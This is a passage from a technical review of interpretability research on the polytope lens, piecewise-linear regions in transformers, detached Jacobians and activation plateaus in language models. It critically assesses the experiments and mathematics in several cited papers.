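Black and colleagues made a riskier comparison using 64 directions they found in layer 4 of GPT2-Small with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). This method approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, with no negative entries or weights. On a "strong" version of the polytope lens, even these directions might cross many boundaries and change meaning as their magnitude changes. For each direction, the team plotted its cosine similarity with the activations and coloured each activation by its code cluster.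 The directions looked largely monosemantic, as did the NMF directions in InceptionV1.

The team accepted that both models seem to represent some features as directions that keep their meaning across all the polytopes of a layer. That is evidence against the strong version, although the test wasn't well suited to checking it. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the plots can't show whether a direction changes its meaning as activations get longer. They also show only the activations most similar to each direction and leave out the smallest clusters. According to the BERT study that the paper cites, a unit can seem simpler than it is when researchers look only at the examples that activate it most. Plotting the length of each activation along the direction, over its whole range, would address both problems.

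The closest later test of the reader's second claim uses single neurons. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded neuron activations in GPT-2, BERT and Llama-3.2-3B for texts with known topics or emotions. They define a neuron as one entry of a transformer layer's output vector. For each concept (a topic or emotion), a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the neurons that responded most strongly, the distributions for different concepts had different averages and often overlapped little. They overlapped more in less responsive neurons and in early layers.

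They then tried to remove one concept at a time. In one condition, they set selected neurons to zero for every input. In the other, they set a selected neuron to zero only when its value lay within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for that concept. The table shows how classification accuracy changed, in percentage points. AG-News contains news stories on four topics, and DBPedia contains encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.

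| Model and data | Target concept, always zeroed | Target concept, zeroed in range | Other concepts, always zeroed | Other concepts, zeroed in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Using ranges harms the other concepts less in every row, so the magnitude of a neuron's activation carries some information about which concept is present. But in Llama the other concepts still lose 48 to 66 points, which suggests that the ranges overlap heavily. If two concepts have equally wide distributions, their averages must be five standard deviations apart before the ranges stop overlapping. The GPT-2 results are cleaner, but Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned that model to sort inputs into these categories, and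 they intervened close to its output.

Other studies report mixed results. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports that the categories of token that activate a language-model neuron overlap across its activation range instead of occupying separate segments, although the highest segments are purer. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides the activation range of each neuron in vision networks into clusters and describes the concepts in each. Of 128 neurons, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, and about 15% responded to related concepts throughout.

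Meaning can therefore vary with magnitude, at least in some neurons. But these studies don't examine polytopes, so they don't show whether the changes happen at polytope boundaries. One could test this by following a polysemantic direction from low to high values, labeling the inputs at each point, and checking whether unusually many later neurons switch where the labels change.

### Measuring boundary density between classes

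The second prediction is that networks place more polytope boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class. Here Black and colleagues used a number instead of their own judgement. For two activations a and b with codes c(a) and c(b), the polytope density is

H(c(a), c(b)) / ‖a − b‖

where H is the Hamming distance and ‖a − b‖ is the Euclidean distance. They divide by distance because photographs of different classes tend to produce activations that are further apart, and a longer path crosses more boundaries anyway.

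They first tried to visualize the effect. The input to inception5a, a late layer of InceptionV1, has 832 channels on a 7 × 7 grid, or 40,768 dimensions. They took a flat slice through the activations of three images, sampled it on a 4,096 × 4,096 grid and computed the code at each point, using every layer from inception5a to the output. After smoothing, the densest part of the slice lay between the three images, but the slice contained too many boundaries to show differences between classes directly.

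In the trained network, pairs of images from the same class had a lower average density than pairs from different classes (t(1873.3) = −14.7, p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶). There was no such difference in an untrained network. The gap in the trained network grew from layer to layer towards the output. Black and colleagues expected this growth because early layers represent details such as lines and curves, which vary a lot between two photographs of dogs, while later layers represent things the photographs share, such as fur and a dog's face.

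The p-value is tiny, but the effect is small. The bars in the published chart differ so little that its vertical axis starts at 80%. If both groups have normal distributions of the same width, we can estimate from the t-value that a random different-class pair has a higher density than a random same-class pair between 60% and 68% of the time, depending on the relative sizes of the groups. Guessing would give 50%. With enough pairs, even a slight difference becomes statistically significant, and this one is too slight for an interpreter to use density to judge reliably whether two images belong to the same class.

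The p-value may also be too small, because a t-test assumes independent observations and two pairs that share an image aren't independent. The team normalised the densities by the average over all pairs of vectors, which suggests that each image appears in many pairs. Shuffling the class labels among the images many times, and recalculating the difference each time, would give a p-value that doesn't assume the pairs are independent.

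More seriously, dividing by distance doesn't completely remove its influence. Suppose again that all boundaries pass through the origin at random angles. For two activations of length 1 separated by an angle θ, the Hamming distance is proportional to θ, but the Euclidean distance is 2 sin(θ/2). Their ratio, the density, is about 6% higher at 90° than at 60°. Different-class pairs would then have a higher density just because they are further apart, even though the boundaries had nothing to do with classes. Density also falls as activations get longer, so a difference in typical length between classes could affect the comparison. Comparing same-class and different-class pairs with matching lengths and angles would rule out both explanations.

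The untrained network was a poor control for such effects. In another experiment, Black and colleagues noticed that their untrained InceptionV1 converged on the same output for different inputs. They suspect a quirk of their version of the network and didn't investigate further. If activations in later layers hardly depend on the image, the codes hardly do either, so they can't differ much between classes. A better control would be a network trained on randomly assigned labels, whose activations should still differ from image to image.

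The team also moved in steps along an arc from the activation for one image to that for another, estimating the density at each step from 150 random points nearby. Starting at inception3a, an earlier layer, density was highest in the middle, where the predicted class changed often, but they called this trend "relatively weak". When they averaged 200 paths, the rise in the middle appeared in earlier layers, and the curve flattened in later ones. They suggest the rise means that the path is leaving the range of typical activations. If so, it may have little to do with classes. The flattening is also somewhat at odds with the comparison of pairs, where the class effect was strongest in later layers.

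Humayun and colleagues provide the closest independent extension, finding that polytope boundaries move towards the decision boundary late in training. In a four-layer network trained on MNIST digits, they computed the exact polytope boundaries in a plane through three training images, and many had gathered along the decision boundary. Locating the boundaries gives more direct evidence than averaging over pairs. They saw similar training dynamics in two networks that use GELU, one of them a small transformer trained on modular addition.

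Humayun and colleagues' results may also explain why the effect in InceptionV1 is small. In their experiments, batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's totals using their mean and spread over many examples, weakened the migration of boundaries. They argue that it pulls boundaries towards the training data. When they trained a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on ImageNet, density near the data kept rising and they saw no migration. The original InceptionV1 had no batch normalisation, but the PyTorch version that Black and colleagues used does. Repeating their comparison on a version without batch normalisation would show whether the effect becomes larger.

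Density also depends on how close the path stays to realistic data. *SplineCam* (2023) found that density increased during training around points on the data manifold, the part of the input space where realistic images lie, whether or not the network had trained on those images. He and colleagues similarly found that regions containing MNIST images tended to be narrower than those containing random points. Not all of these findings agree with Humayun and colleagues', so the stage of training and the architecture evidently matter. A difference in density between two places isn't enough to show that a class boundary caused it.

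### What happens when an activation is rescaled

Black and colleagues' third prediction was that scaling up an activation along a fixed direction would preserve its meaning only until it reached a region with dense polytope boundaries. If so, the predicted class should tend to change as the activation passes through such a region, and should stay the same where boundaries are sparse.

They took the activation for a photograph at inception3a, multiplied it by different factors, and recorded the class scores and the local density of boundaries. Density peaked about halfway between the origin and the original activation. They found a similar peak in every direction they tried, which suggested that a shell of tightly packed boundaries surrounded the origin. Further out, the boundaries became sparser, but the predicted class still changed many times. They therefore called the support partial,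 and proposed that boundaries mark only the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

Even that reading is doubtful, because the shell also appeared when the team replaced the photograph's activation with Gaussian noise. A random direction has no particular meaning, so the shell can't be specific to meaningful directions. They suspected that it appears because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

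The biases are another possible cause. The boundary of a neuron with weights w and bias b is |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, at least in the first layer after the activation. In the two-neuron network from the first section, the boundary of h₁ is 0.71 from the origin and that of h₂ passes through it. If many neurons have similar ratios of bias to weight length, their boundaries will be about equally far from the origin and form a shell. Density must also fall further out, because a ray crosses each of these flat boundaries at most once.

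This would explain why the untrained network had no shell. Networks often start training with all their biases at zero, so every boundary passes through the origin and none can surround it. The difference between the trained and untrained networks might then show only that training changed the biases. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) found the smallest and most tightly packed regions near the origin in a small network trained to fit a sine-shaped curve. That task has no classes, so class boundaries can't explain why the regions were packed there.

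The class changes at large scales are easier to explain. As the input is stretched within a polytope, each class score changes linearly, so the highest score can pass from one class to another without any neuron switching, as it could in the three-neuron network. With 1,000 classes, this can happen up to 999 times in one polytope. Black and colleagues suggest a related reason, that large activations can move a long way even when the transformations applied to them change little. For either reason, the prediction can change even where density is low.

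The published plots of density and class scores for photographs cover only two images. A stronger test would use hundreds and compare the density at each class change with the density at random points on the same ray. It should also compare boundary density with a simpler measure. For example, one could record the lengths of ordinary activations at that layer and flag scaled activations whose lengths fall outside the usual range. If this predicted class changes as accurately as boundary density did, interpreters wouldn't need polytopes to know when an activation has been scaled too far.

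Researchers have found codes more useful for a related problem, recognising inputs unlike the training data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups inputs by the Hamming distance between their codes as part of its detection method. Gaines and Bi list similar uses of that distance in data compression and clustering. These applications use codes to measure similarity between inputs, and don't test whether a direction changes its meaning where boundaries are dense.

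## How far the mathematics carries over to transformers

The exact results for ReLU networks all depend on the output being an affine function of the input once we know which neurons are on. In a transformer, multiplying by a matrix, adding a bias and adding a layer's output to the residual stream all preserve this property, but normalisation, attention and the activation functions of most current models do not.

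### The parts of a block

The mathematics carries over to an MLP with ReLUs. If the MLP computes Ah + c for every residual stream vector h in some polytope, adding its output back to the stream gives (A + I)h + c, where I is the identity matrix. This map is still affine on the same polytope.

GELU is only approximately piecewise linear. Its second derivative is zero only at z = ±√2, so no stretch of its graph is exactly straight, and an MLP built from it generally has no region with a single affine map. Away from zero, however, the graph is nearly straight, and at z = 4 it lies only about 0.0001 below the ReLU's. A GELU network therefore resembles a ReLU network with blurred boundaries between regions, which is what soft spline codes describe.

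SwiGLU departs further from piecewise linearity because it multiplies two functions of the input. Take a single unit that outputs Swish(x₁) × x₂, where Swish(z) is z times the logistic sigmoid of z. At (2, 3) it gives 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, and at (4, 6) it gives 23.57, so doubling the input more than quadruples the output. Replacing Swish with a ReLU would give the unit a flat boundary at x₁ = 0, but on the positive side it would compute x₁x₂, which is quadratic, so even a definite on/off code would not pick out an affine map.

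Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that approximates it. By a standard theorem, the approximation can be made as accurate as desired. On a finite dataset, a close enough approximation also leaves the model's top prediction unchanged on every example, barring ties. But the regions are then regions of the approximating network, and they depend on its accuracy. For example, if we approximate the GELU curve between z = −3 and z = 3 by joining points on it with straight lines, 19 equal pieces are enough for an error of at most 0.01, and 190 are enough for 0.0001. Both partitions are legitimate approximations, and there is no basis in the original network for preferring either.

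RMSNorm gives every vector the same length, so it bends a straight segment into an arc unless the segment lies on a line through the origin. Affine maps keep straight segments straight, so RMSNorm isn't affine on any region, however small. It can also make regions non-convex. In the two-neuron network from the first section, h₁ is on in the half-plane x₁ + x₂ > 1. With an RMSNorm in front, h₁ is on in a wedge 120° wide around the direction (1, 1) and off in the other 240°. The off region isn't convex, so the proof that every code has a convex region fails at the first neuron.

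Attention makes the map at one position depend on the other tokens. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of one number each, a for the earlier token and b for the current one, and the queries, keys and values all equal the embeddings. At the current position, the scores are ab and b². With a = 1 and b = 2, softmax turns the scores 2 and 4 into the weights 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 0.12 × 1 + 0.88 × 2 = 1.88. With a = 3 and the same b, the scores are 6 and 4, so the current token's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.12 and the output is 2.88. The weights also change smoothly with both inputs, so they are not constant on any region.

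### One token and no normalisation

If a prompt has only one token, softmax gives that token a weight of 1, so attention just multiplies its vector by two fixed matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix. Ma and Wolfinger's Theorem 4.6 applies this fact to a transformer that reads a single token and whose MLPs use a piecewise-linear activation function such as the ReLU. Each block is a linear step followed by a piecewise-linear one, so any chain of blocks is piecewise linear too. The input space and the space at every layer therefore divide into regions that each have one affine map.

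The theorem's formula omits normalisation, which models such as Llama, which Ma and Wolfinger go on to study, use. In their appendix, they acknowledge that RMSNorm is not affine but argue that it preserves the assignment of vectors to regions established by earlier computations. This is true, since rescaling a vector can't change which region it came from, but it isn't enough for the theorem, which also requires every later layer to be affine on that region.

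A calculation shows where this fails. In a Llama-style block, attention reads a normalised copy of the stream, so with one token it turns h into h + Mh/r. Here M is the product of the two fixed matrices and r is the root mean square of h. A neuron in the following MLP with weights w and no bias switches where

w·h + (w·Mh)/r = 0

This boundary is generally curved because r depends on h. For example, if h has two entries, with w·h = h₁ and w·Mh = −h₂, the boundary passes through (0.5, 0.19), (1, 1) and (1.2, 1.92), which don't lie on a straight line. The exact theorem therefore applies only to models without normalisation. Researchers have removed every LayerNorm from some GPT-2 models, which meet that condition but still use GELU.

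For longer prompts, Ma and Wolfinger split each attention update into the update the token would receive if it attended only to itself and a remainder, Δ, which comes from the context. In their account, a vector passes through the theorem's fixed piecewise-linear network, and Δ can push it into a different region at each layer. The split is exact because Δ is defined as the remainder. But Δ contains the whole effect of softmax, and the theorem doesn't limit its size or direction, so the account explains little about why a vector moves from one region to another. Its main use is in the Geometric Lens, a method that decodes a hidden vector by dropping Δ from all the remaining layers.

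### Attention with fixed keys

Other theorists keep the context and simplify the softmax. They divide the scores by a number called the temperature. As the temperature shrinks towards zero, all the weight moves to the token with the highest score, and attention copies that token's value vector. The tools for studying this limit come from tropical geometry, which uses an arithmetic where taking the maximum replaces addition and addition replaces multiplication.

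Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, prove that in this limit a fixed set of keys divides the space of queries into a power diagram. Each key k is the centre of a cell and has weight ‖k‖². The algebra is the same as for a ReLU layer. For a query q,

‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k

so the cell with the smallest value on the left belongs to the key with the highest score.

These diagrams are quite restricted. The boundary between the cells of k₁ and k₂ lies where q·(k₁ − k₂) = 0, which passes through the origin. Every cell is therefore a cone, so for a single head, the highest-scoring key depends only on the query's direction. This part of a transformer fits the directions view at least as well as the polytope lens. A head also has at most one cell per token, and some keys may have none. For example, if three keys lie on a line, the middle one has no cell because its score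 is always between the other two.

Some of this survives at ordinary temperatures. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the largest weight is the same at every temperature, and the boundaries between winners are exact in real models too, as long as the keys stay fixed. But the output is no longer constant inside a cell. Su and Liu prove that if the winner's scaled score leads all the others by at least g, the output differs from the winner's value vector by at most

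(N − 1)e^(−g) × D

where N is the number of tokens and D is the largest distance from the winner's value vector to another token's. With 1,000 tokens, a lead of 11.5 keeps the difference to about 1% of D. With a lead of 5, the winner may have only 13% of the weight, and the cell then identifies a token that contributes little to the output. Su and Liu state that softmax attention at a positive temperature is generally not affine on any open region.

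Fixing the keys is a further restriction, because in self-attention the current token supplies a key as well as the query. When that key varies with the input, the inequalities that determine which token scores highest are generally quadratic in the input, as Su and Liu note. For example, suppose the query and key both equal the current token's vector x, and the only other token has the fixed vector a. The current token attends mostly to itself where x·x > x·a. In two dimensions, this is the area outside the circle whose diameter runs from the origin to a, so the boundary is curved even at zero temperature with the rest of the context fixed.

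Su and Liu also count regions, assuming ReLU MLPs, no normalisation, zero temperature and a single varying token. If each layer has fewer heads than the stream has dimensions, the maximum number of regions grows as N^(HL), where H is the number of heads per layer and L the number of layers. For GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads per layer and 12 layers, the exponent is 144. They show that a transformer can reach this growth rate by folding the space repeatedly, much as Montúfar and colleagues did for ReLU networks. Ordinary training doesn't seem to produce such folding in small ReLU networks, so there is little reason to expect a trained transformer to come near the maximum.

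In *The Geometry of Thought*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) claim that, in the same zero-temperature limit, attention outputs the maximum of score plus value over all tokens. They conclude that a stack of layers runs a path-finding algorithm, which they connect with chain-of-thought reasoning. The formula is wrong. If two tokens have scores 2 and 1 and values 0 and 5, attention outputs 0, the value of the highest-scoring token, but the formula gives 6. Their proof correctly derives the highest-scoring token's value, then equates it with the maximum of score plus value. Su and Liu do obtain a maximum of this kind, but only for an artificial family of models whose values change exponentially with temperature. The path-finding interpretation depends on the incorrect formula, so this argument does not support it.

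### Imitating a piecewise-linear function

Transformers can also closely approximate piecewise-linear functions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) studies maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions. These networks can represent any continuous piecewise-linear function. The paper proves that three transformer layers can approximate a maxout layer as closely as desired, with attention taking the maxima and the MLPs supplying affine maps. It also shows that the number of linear regions in the functions a transformer can approximate grows exponentially with depth.

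Attention can approximate a maximum. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values a and b and scores λa and λb. As λ grows, the attention weight shifts to the token with the larger value, so the output approaches max(a, b). With b = 0 and λ = 100, the output is within 0.003 of ReLU(a) for every a.

That output is still a smooth curve with no straight piece, so a transformer can approximate a piecewise-linear function without being piecewise linear itself. The construction of Gu and colleagues also uses ReLU MLPs and has no normalisation. Its weights are chosen for the purpose, so it gives no evidence that trained models compute this way.

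### Freezing a model at one input

All these results change the transformer or restrict its input. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) instead works with trained language models as they are, but does not divide the input space into linear regions. Its method finds a linear map that reproduces the model's output for one prompt. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), more accurately calls the result "pointwise" linear, because the map holds only at the input for which it was computed.

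The idea is to write each nonlinear operation as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. Golden runs the model on a prompt x*, and then holds the input-dependent factors at the values they had during that run:

| Operation | Held at its value for x* | Still free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | the quantity that divides the vector | the vector |
| Swish or GELU | the factor that multiplies z | z |
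| SwiGLU, Swish(Wx) × Zx | Swish(Wx) | Zx |
| Attention | the softmax weights | the values |

If the model has no biases, what remains is linear in the token embeddings. Differentiating it gives one matrix Jᵢ for each input token, and these matrices satisfy

y* = J₀x₀* + J₁x₁* + … + J_k x_k*

Here xᵢ* is the embedding of token i, and y* is the final vector passed to the unembedding. Golden calls the set of matrices the detached Jacobian, after the PyTorch command "detach", which makes PyTorch treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates.

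In the attention example with a = 1 and b = 2, holding the weights fixed gives the coefficients 0.12 and 0.88, which reproduce the output of 1.88. The ordinary Jacobian also includes the effect of the inputs on the weights. Its entries are −0.09 for a and 1.20 for b, and multiplying them by the inputs and adding the results gives 2.30. Golden found the same contrast in language models, where the ordinary Jacobian did not come close to reproducing the output.

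The detached Jacobian reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. In the first version of the paper, the relative error was around 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ with 16-bit arithmetic. Golden applied the method to Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2 models, the largest of which was a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B. The later version of the paper used 64-bit arithmetic on models up to Qwen 3 14B and reduced the error to below 10⁻¹³.

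The error falls as the arithmetic becomes more precise because the formula is an identity. The frozen model performs the same multiplications as the original, so their outputs can differ only through rounding. The tiny error is good evidence that Golden implemented the method correctly, but not that the matrices explain the prediction, since any correct implementation would pass the test whatever the model had learned.

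The computation is practical for short prompts. In Llama 3.2 3B, each matrix is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing all the matrices for an eight-token prompt takes about ten seconds on one GPU. For longer prompts, Golden uses an approximation that finds only the most important directions in each matrix. The longest test covered just over 400 tokens and found a single direction per token.

### What the matrices contain

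Each of these matrices has about 9.4 million entries, so Golden summarises it with a singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of terms s u vᵀ in order of decreasing strength s. Each term takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by s, and adds that amount of an output direction u. Golden then looks for the vocabulary tokens that best match each direction, comparing v with the input embeddings and u with the unembedding.

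For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The strongest output directions match "most" and "first". The input directions match "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and some tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

Only a few terms dominate each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. This means the squared strengths of all the other terms add up to an average of 6% of the strongest term's in Llama and 1% in Qwen.

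The same method works for the output of each layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the decoded tokens for the Marin prompt are unintelligible in early layers. By layer 25 they include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and the predicted word, "only", becomes prominent a few layers later. The last layer in Golden's table also has "span", "deck", "coast" and places including Kuwait, the Nile, Edmonton and Tulsa. Golden describes the places as having notable bridges, but almost any list of places would fit that description.

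When Qwen 3 4B is given an English phrase, its weaker output directions often include related Chinese words. For "The broken", these include the words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window, all things that can break. Golden found multilingual patterns of this kind for 38 of 100 phrases, and they were largely absent from Llama 3.2 3B. Golden also suggests that Llama's directions are more abstract and Qwen's more concrete, but only 14 of the 100 phrases fit that contrast.

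Golden also used the matrices to change what models write. The method computes the matrix at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixes the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B, given the start of a sentence about a painting, continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Gemma 3 12B wrote about a nonexistent Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden published three such examples as pilot results and argues that they validate the matrices as representations of meaning.

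### Many matrices give the same output

Reproducing one output barely constrains a matrix. For a one-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the equation y* = Jx* places 3,072 conditions on 9.4 million entries. Adding any matrix that sends x* to zero gives another solution. One solution requires no knowledge of the model's internal workings at all:

J = y* x*ᵀ / ‖x*‖²

This matrix has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its output direction is the model's output, so it decodes to the predicted tokens, and its input direction is the embedding of the input token. For a longer prompt, one can give each token an equal share of y* and build its matrix the same way. Low rank and a leading direction that matches the prediction are therefore weak evidence that the detached Jacobian has captured the computation. The weaker directions are more promising evidence, because this trivial matrix has none. It could produce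 Qwen's Chinese words for breakable objects only by copying them from the output.

Golden's matrices do follow the model's own structure, and they reproduce the output of every layer as well as the final one. That rules out the trivial matrix, but it still leaves a choice about which factors to freeze. For the SwiGLU unit with output Swish(x₁) × x₂, several choices work at the input (2, 3):

| Held fixed | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Output |
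|---|---|---|---|
| Swish(x₁), as Golden does | 0 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| x₂ and the sigmoid inside Swish | 2.64 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Average of these two maps | 1.32 | 0.88 | 5.28 |
| Nothing (ordinary derivatives) | 3.27 | 1.76 | 11.83 |

The first three rows all reproduce the output exactly, but one credits it entirely to x₂, another entirely to x₁, and the third to both equally. Exact reconstruction therefore can't determine which is right. A Llama MLP contains thousands of these units in every layer, so a different convention could give substantially different matrices and perhaps different decoded words.

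Freezing also leaves out how the model computes its attention weights. Golden holds these weights fixed, so the matrices show only what each token contributes given them. In the attention example, the coefficient of a is 0.12, so raising a from 1 to 1.1 with the weights frozen would raise the output by 0.012. When the model recomputes the weights, the output falls by 0.008, because the larger a draws weight away from b, which has the higher value.

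In a ReLU network without biases, the same matrix reproduces the output and predicts exactly how the output changes while the input stays in the polytope. A transformer needs a different matrix for each purpose. The ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of very small input changes but doesn't reproduce the output. The detached Jacobian does reproduce it, but can mispredict even the direction in which a small input change moves the output.

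Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian becomes very different a short distance from the input, but argues that the points in between matter less because a language model only ever receives the embeddings of real tokens. However, people usually want an explanation to cover what would have happened with a different word, and changing a word changes the frozen factors. For example, the matrices for "The bridge out of Marin is the" don't predict what the model would do if the prompt named another place.

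The steering examples test the matrices on new input, but they can't distinguish the detached Jacobian from simpler alternatives. If one term s u vᵀ dominates a matrix, applying the matrix to any input gives roughly a multiple of u. Steering with it amounts to adding a fixed vector that decodes to "Bridge", which is already a common way to steer language models. The trivial matrix built from the same layer's output would add a similar vector.

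A more demanding test would use the weaker directions to predict the behaviour of the original, unfrozen model. One could remove a decoded input direction from a token's embedding and check whether the matching output words become less likely. The effect should be larger than for random directions of the same size, and larger than for directions from matrices that freeze the other SwiGLU factor. If directions from both kinds of matrix predicted the model's behaviour equally well, the decoded words would depend little on Golden's choice of what to freeze.

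## Perturbation experiments on language models

One can change an activation in a transformer and measure how the output responds, instead of freezing the transformer at one input. This doesn't require piecewise linearity, so it works on any transformer. Researchers have used it to find regions of activation space where the output barely changes. These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes.

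### Moving from one activation to another

Take two prompts, run the model on each, and record the residual stream vector at the last token after the first layer. Call these vectors A and B. Then run the model on the first prompt again, replace A with the mixture A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers run as usual. If F(X) is the last layer's output when X takes the place of A, the experiment measures

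d(α) = ‖F(A + α(B − A)) − F(A)‖

as α goes from 0 to 1. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1.

If the remaining layers computed a single affine map with matrix J, the output would move by αJ(B − A), and the curve would be a straight diagonal. In trained models, the curve often stays low at first, jumps near the middle and then levels off. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) infer that A and B lie in two stable regions with a sharp boundary between them. Other researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus.

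Janiak and colleagues used 50 values of α and tested models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2-0.5B, the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" gave a sharp jump. The model's preference between the two most likely next words, "quiet" and "a", switched in much the same way. Two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave a nearly straight line, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region.

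That last inference is shaky because dividing by d(1) hides how far the output moved. Models with random weights also give nearly straight lines, and the researchers conclude that those models have no stable regions. Reporting d(1) would separate the two cases, since it should be small when A and B share a region.

The larger experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The median curve was sharper in larger models of both families. In OLMo it also became sharper with training, though this levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one. Janiak and colleagues also coloured flat slices of OLMo-7B's activation space by output. The colours blended smoothly in an untrained model and formed solid patches with sharp edges after training. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

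A random ReLU network has about as many polytopes as a trained one, so having many polytopes isn't enough to produce plateaus. Training creates the stable regions, which is the kind of evidence the argument for polytopes lacked.

It is less clear whether the regions correspond to meanings, as Janiak and colleagues suggest. In Qwen2-0.5B, the two passages in each pair consistently ended in the same token for the straightest curves and in different tokens for the sharpest jumps. One of the pairs with the straightest curves consists of a passage about striking up a tune and another about the sale of furniture, which have nothing obvious in common except a final "the". After only one layer, the vector probably still reflects mostly the token itself, so these regions may separate words more than meanings.

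### One boundary and hundreds of gates

To compare stable regions with polytopes, Janiak and colleagues counted sign changes in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B. This model uses SwiGLU, so they recorded the sign of each gate's linear output before the smooth activation function. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates typically had different signs at α = 0 and α = 1, although the output seemed to cross only one boundary between stable regions.

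SwiGLU gates are the nearest equivalent to polytope boundaries in these models, although they don't define exact polytopes. The result suggests that single polytopes are too fine a unit for describing the models, because crossing most boundaries makes no visible difference to the output. An interpreter who described every polytope on the path would need hundreds of descriptions to explain one change in behaviour. This supports Black and colleagues' decision to look for meaning in groups of polytopes.

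Janiak and colleagues call the count a weak lower bound on the number of polytope boundaries crossed. The count covers one layer of one small model and misses any gate that switches and then switches back. They didn't measure the size or number of the stable regions directly.

Another weakness of the count is that its two endpoints lie on opposite sides of the jump. If the vector that reaches the last layer barely moves along the plateaus, most of the gates in that layer must switch during the jump. The count would then show that a stable boundary consists of many polytope boundaries close together, but not that a stable region contains many polytopes. Counting switches only along the plateaus, and in early layers, would settle this. The original conclusion is probably still right, because Qwen2-0.5B has over 100,000 gates, and in ReLU networks the number of boundaries on a line usually grows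 in proportion to the number of neurons.

A stable region also has no exact boundary. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) defines similar regions and notes that their extent depends on how one measures the change in output and how much change one tolerates. Any figure for the number of polytopes in a stable region would depend on the same two choices.

### Plateaus around real and artificial activations

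Heimersheim and Mendel had already found these plateaus in GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024). They rotated one activation towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed, rather than mixing two activations. The output probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from a random vector, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. So in this model, plateaus surround the activations that text produces, but not arbitrary points in the same part of the space.

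Heimersheim and Mendel measured the change in probabilities by KL divergence, which can show a plateau that the model's layers didn't create. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved activations along a straight line just before the unembedding, where no layers remain to create a plateau, and KL divergence still gave a step-shaped curve. However, Heimersheim and Mendel also found plateaus using the distance between late-layer activations, so the effect isn't only an artefact of KL divergence.

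They also found that moving towards another real activation seemed to end the plateau sooner than moving in a random direction, but this finding has held up less well. They obtained each direction by subtracting the starting activation from a target. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that directions containing this subtraction change the output more on average. Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in the original comparison.

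Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether an activation built from dictionary entries could have a plateau. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the entries active in a real activation, then replaced them in one of two ways. The first kind of replacement used entries that were active about as often as the originals, and the second also matched their angles to the strongest entry. Activations of the second kind worked almost as well as real ones as targets to move towards. The output changed fastest after 43 steps on average, compared with 41 for real targets and 52 for random ones. They did much worse as starting points, where their plateaus were about as weak as those around random vectors.

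A plausible handful of directions is therefore not enough to make an activation behave like a real one. The difference may come from which features occur together, which Giglemiani and colleagues didn't control for. They also observed that the "flat" part of a curve usually rises in a straight line, so a plateau is flat only compared with the jump.

### Error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a prediction from theory. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how a network could compute with more features than it has neurons. In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of on/off features and switches on when at least two of them are present. Averaging all the neurons that read a given pair of features shows whether both are present, though other features add a small error.

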